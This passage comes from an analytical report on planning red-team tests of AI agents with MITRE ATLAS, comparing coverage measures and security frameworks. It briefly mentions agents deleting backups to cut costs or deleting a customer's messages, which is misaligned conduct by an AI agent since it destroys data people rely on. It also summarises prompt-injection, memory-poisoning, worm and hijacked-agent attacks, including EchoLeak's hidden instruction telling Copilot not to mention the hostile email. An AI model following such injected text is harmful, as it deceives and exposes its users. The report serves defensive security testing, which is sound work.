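|---|---|---|
| Malicious tool or skill | OpenClaw skill | Postmark tool; OpenClaw skills |
| Theft of data through indirect injection | EchoLeak, SearchLeak, Slack AI | Crude attempts on web pages; no confirmed theft |
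| Destructive commands given to an agent | Claude's computer-use agent | Amazon Q; the code failed to run |
| False entries in an agent's memory | ChatGPT | None recorded |
| Injection that spreads by copying itself | Morris II, an email worm | None recorded |
| AI service as a hidden command channel | Grok and Copilot | SesameOp |

Supply-chain attacks have the best evidence of real harm, while indirect prompt injection has many successful demonstrations but little evidence of successful use in real attacks. The Postmark case shows why a "realized" grade can mislead. It includes AML.T0086, the technique that the email assistant's test plan used for stolen invoices, but the attacker never had to manipulate a model because the malicious code copied legitimate emails that the agents were sending.

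Laboratory success rates can't predict how often such thefts happen. In a fuzzing experiment, the hostile text always reaches the agent, and the fuzzer can revise it after each failure. Someone who plants text on a web page may not know which agents will read it, what tools they have or whether the attack worked. This may help explain why the web injections succeeded in 1.6% of runs, while the fuzzers succeeded on about 70% of the tasks in some sets. An attacker who had studied a company's assistant could succeed more often than the 1.6% rate suggests.

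Attackers may also have had easier options. Google suggests that they consider whether an attack is worthwhile, and that hijacked AI systems often failed to carry out malicious actions in the past. It expects attacks to become more common as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

Many of the recorded cases began with ordinary security failures, such as an unclaimed package name, an access key with too many permissions, or a control panel without a login. In another incident, criminals used stolen passwords and keys to run cloud AI models on victims' accounts. The security company Sysdig estimated that this could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day. A prompt-injection fuzzer would miss all of these incidents. To catch the Postmark theft, a tester would have needed to inspect the emails that left the mail server, because the agent's tool calls would have listed only the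 intended recipients.

Few thefts by prompt injection have been confirmed, but that may also be because victims haven't noticed them. EchoLeak needed no click and included instructions for Copilot not to mention the hostile email in its answer, so a worker whose data leaked this way might have seen nothing unusual to report.

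## How much of the threat to agents ATLAS covers

A company that red-teams its agents will want to know how much of the threat the tests covered. The answer depends on what it counts:

- *Catalogue coverage* is the share of the threats to a system that appear in ATLAS.
- *Technique coverage* is the share of the ATLAS techniques in the test plan that the team tried at least once.
- *Variant coverage* is the share of the known ways to carry out those techniques that the team tried.

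### A full score from a narrow test

Suppose the team testing the email assistant lists 12 threats to it and finds nine of them in ATLAS, so catalogue coverage is 75%. The test plan has three techniques and the team tries all three, so technique coverage is 100%. Before testing, the team also lists the main variants of each technique. For prompt injection, it combines PIAtlas's six classes of attack with four places to hide text in an email (the subject line, the body, an attachment and a quoted reply), which gives 24 variants.

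| Technique | Variants listed | Variants tried |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Injection, indirect (AML.T0051) | 24 | 2 |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) | 6 | 1 |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 35 | 4 |

Variant coverage is 4 out of 35, or 11%. If the assistant resisted all four, the team could accurately report that it had tested every planned technique and seen no successful attacks, but that report would badly mislead a buyer. Real test sets can also be narrow. Two widely used benchmarks each cover only two of PIAtlas's six classes.

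Variant coverage can mislead too. The team wrote the list of 35 itself, and a shorter list would have given a better score. The measure also counts a variant as tried after a single run, which is not enough to detect an attack that works only occasionally.

Some claims about ATLAS coverage are made without testing any attacks. *Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2025) proposes layered defences, matches the layers to ATLAS's tactics and concludes that this mapping helps confirm that the design addresses the tactics effectively. Such a comparison can reveal a tactic that the designers forgot, but only an attack on a working system could show whether a defence works.

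### MITRE's findings on ATT&CK coverage

Users of ATT&CK have had this problem for longer. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues) notes that organisations increasingly judge their security by the share of ATT&CK techniques they cover, and that vendors use ATT&CK in their marketing. Teams often chart this coverage, marking a technique green once they have a detection rule labelled with it. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) argues that two organisations can mark the same technique green and still differ greatly in their ability to detect it.

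Feffer, who works at MITRE, divides each technique into *implementations*, or distinct ways of carrying it out. For example, an intruder can schedule a program on a Windows computer by using PowerShell, editing the registry or calling a built-in scheduling program. If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two, the implementation coverage is 2/8. MITRE built the list of implementations by combining ATT&CK's descriptions with Atomic Red Team, a public collection of small attack tests, and using a language model to break each one into steps.

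A high fraction isn't enough, because the rules might be easy to evade. Feffer also scores the signals that each rule relies on. *Robustness* is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid producing the signal. A particular filename is not a robust signal, since the attacker can rename the file. *Precision* is how well the signal separates attacks from legitimate activity. Cunningham (2026) similarly treats coverage as only one of six measures for choosing which logs to collect, alongside robustness, noise, timeliness, richness of detail, and context. *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's study of 144 Windows detection rules mentioned earlier, came from the same line of research.

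Much of this reasoning applies to ATLAS. A label on a test doesn't show which variants the testers tried, just as a label on a rule doesn't show which implementations it detects. A filter that looks for known injection phrases lacks robustness, like the filename rule, because an attacker can easily reword the text. A limit on who can receive the assistant's emails is more robust because it doesn't depend on the wording. A filter has poor precision if it also holds back genuine mail.

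The fractions are only an analogy, because a detection rule and an attack test measure different things. Implementation coverage describes what defenders would notice. A red team could try every variant on its list and succeed with all of them, so its coverage would be complete even though the agent was very insecure.

The total is also harder to define for agents. Windows has a limited number of ways to schedule a task, so a count such as "eight implementations" can be meaningful. Nobody can list every way to phrase a hostile request, so any total for prompt injection depends on how someone groups the texts. MITRE's automatic calculator also relies on detailed records of what Windows logs contain, whereas identifying data sources and detection methods for ATLAS was still a goal in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's roadmap for 2026.

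### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) comes close to measuring catalogue coverage by scoring ATLAS and 15 other sets of security guidance. The paper responds to a request for information from NIST.

The researchers compiled an 86-chapter description of how multi-agent systems work. They then had a generative AI model look for threats in each part and explain how each threat differed from those facing a single model, which produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed the candidates, and the researchers organised the threats into 193 items in nine categories.

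Each framework received a score from 1 to 3 on every item, where 1 meant minimal guidance, 2 meant moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 meant a direct and specific mitigation. Nguyen and colleagues counted an item as covered if it scored at least 2. ATLAS covered 102 items (52.8%). The Agentic Security Initiative from OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of software risks, covered the most, with 126 items (65.3%).

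The table compares ATLAS's average scores with the best in each category. The paper gives ATLAS's averages for only three categories, but its other totals are enough to calculate combined averages for the rest.

| Category | Items | ATLAS average | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 7 | 2.14 | 2.14 (ATLAS, OWASP and a US defence department toolkit) |
| Trust exploitation | 34 | 2.09 | 2.09 (ATLAS) |
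| Workflow architecture | 16 | 2.06 | 2.06 (ATLAS) |
| Memory poisoning; timing and monitoring | 28 | 1.79 | 2.12 (OWASP); 1.83 (ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency) |
| Agent-tool coupling; identity and provenance | 40 | 1.60 | 2.00; 2.16 (both OWASP) |
| Data leakage; non-determinism | 68 | 1.19 | 1.71; 1.68 (both the defence toolkit) |

ATLAS did well on injection because it has separate techniques for writing, disguising and delivering hostile prompts. Nguyen and colleagues also considered it the most comprehensive of the 16 on tampered models and poisoned training data. Its lead on trust exploitation is more surprising, since none of its tactics specifically covers communication between agents. The researchers credited it for general techniques such as Impersonation and for a case study of an email worm, and indirect coverage can score a 2 on the scale.

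ATLAS scores lowest on data leakage and non-determinism, with an average of 1.19 on a scale that starts at 1. It can have covered at most 13 of the 68 items in these two categories, so they account for at least 55 of the 91 items it missed. Non-determinism means that an agent may plan or act differently when it repeats the same task, which can cause harm without any attacker.

Nguyen and colleagues' averages show that ATLAS covers a majority of the items in each of the injection, trust exploitation and workflow architecture categories. This contradicts the claim in their abstract that no framework covers a majority of any category. ATLAS averages 2.14 on the seven injection items, for a total of 15 points. If it had covered only three items, it could have scored at most 13 (three 3s and four 1s), so it must have covered at least four. The same reasoning applies to the other two categories.

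The ranking depends heavily on how the researchers divided up the threats. Injection accounts for 7 of the 193 items, or about 4% of the score, while data leakage and non-determinism account for 35%. Some of the items aren't attacks, so a catalogue of attacks should score poorly on them. One concerns customer-service agents that store users' complaints in separate databases, so that nobody notices a fault they all share. Another item, which no framework covered, is called "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks".

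Frameworks also score higher on the scale for including defences, which favours OWASP over ATLAS. OWASP's initiative includes a list of ten broad risks, such as "Agent Goal Hijack" and "Cascading Failures", and recommends controls for them, whereas ATLAS describes the steps an attacker takes. OWASP gives EchoLeak as an example of goal hijacking, which helps a team recognise the risk, but a sequence of ATLAS techniques is more useful for planning a test of it. OWASP's lead of 24 items is a good reason to consult its lists when deciding which harms to test, but it doesn't show that an OWASP-based test would find more weaknesses.

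### Gaps that later releases have narrowed

Nguyen and colleagues scored the spring 2025 release of ATLAS, which came out before MITRE added its main group of agent techniques that autumn. The table compares the main gaps with entries in the July 2026 data file and on MITRE's D3FEND site.

| Gap | Relevant entries since spring 2025 | What these entries leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks through an agent's tools | Poisoned tools (AML.T0104, AML.T0110); poisoned data that a tool retrieves (AML.T0099) | Harmful combinations of honest tools |
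| Identity and stolen keys | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | Proof of which agent sent a message |
| Data leakage | Data from AI Services (AML.T0085); Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | Leaks through GPU memory or network traffic patterns |
| Failures that spread between agents | AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) | The route from one agent to another |
| Non-determinism | None of the agent entries above | Harm from ordinary variation, with no attacker |

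Two other additions cover what an attacker can do with an agent after taking it over. In *AI Agent* (AML.T0108), the attacker uses an agent already on the victim's computer to receive and run commands. An agent suits this because it can often run programs and reach the internet. The attacker can keep control of it by changing its settings or memory, as HiddenLayer's researchers did with OpenClaw. In *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation* (AML.T0101), the attacker uses an agent's tools to destroy files.

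The 52.8% is therefore out of date, and ATLAS would probably score higher now, but it might still not overtake OWASP. It would need to cover 25 more items, and at most 36 of those it missed were outside data leakage and non-determinism. New entries about tools and memory would have to cover most of those 36, and OWASP's guidance may also have improved.

Documents based on ATLAS can remain out of date even when MITRE updates ATLAS every month. Nguyen and colleagues found that a US defence department guide from July 2025 took its list of threats from ATLAS but concentrated on older attacks on machine-learning models. The guide had no suitable controls for poisoned tool descriptions. A company that follows such a guide may think it is using ATLAS when it is using only part of an old version.

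### Arguments for and against ATLAS as a test plan

The simplest argument for planning tests with ATLAS is that it gives everyone the same names for attack techniques. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. But a shared list can also become a checkbox exercise, as with the email team's 100%, and some testing tools attach ATLAS labels to tests that don't check the labelled technique.

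ATLAS also draws on real events, which Srivastava and colleagues consider an advantage because case studies and red-team demonstrations make realistic scenarios easier to design. A team can start from an attack that worked and adapt its steps. But most of the recent case studies are researchers' exercises, so criminals may behave differently.

A team with time to test only a few techniques can use the maturity grades to justify its choice. The grades favour older attacks, because a new technique has had less time to appear in an incident. Excluding techniques based on their grades makes this bias worse, but a team can avoid some of it by using the grades only to decide the order of its tests.

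The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticizes ATLAS for relying on documented attacks rather than forward-looking scenarios. It also finds gaps in content safety, multimodal attacks (those that use images or sound, for example) and the coordination of agents. The first criticism is partly about speed, and MITRE has become faster. It published the OpenClaw investigation six days after the last of the four cases came to light. ATLAS also accepts techniques graded "feasible", so a technique can be included even if it has had no victims.

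Someone has to demonstrate a technique before MITRE can list it, so a team that wants to find new attacks also needs to search beyond ATLAS, using fuzzers or human attackers. The team has to define the harm it is looking for, but it doesn't need to name the method in advance. It can look for a matching ATLAS technique after an attack succeeds.

Another objection is that agents can do serious damage when nobody attacks them. OWASP's ten risks include "Rogue Agents", with the example of an agent that deletes backups to reduce costs. ATLAS has an entry for destroying data through an agent's tools (AML.T0101), but MITRE defines it as something an adversary does. The entry would not apply if the email assistant deleted a customer's messages because it misread an ordinary request, even though the customer would lose just as much as in an attack.

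Defenders of ATLAS can reply that a catalogue of attackers' behaviour would be less useful if it included every software fault, and that developers have other ways to test reliability. A red team can still catch some of these faults with little extra work. It already runs the assistant without hostile emails to measure benign utility, and it can check those runs for deletions and messages that nobody requested.
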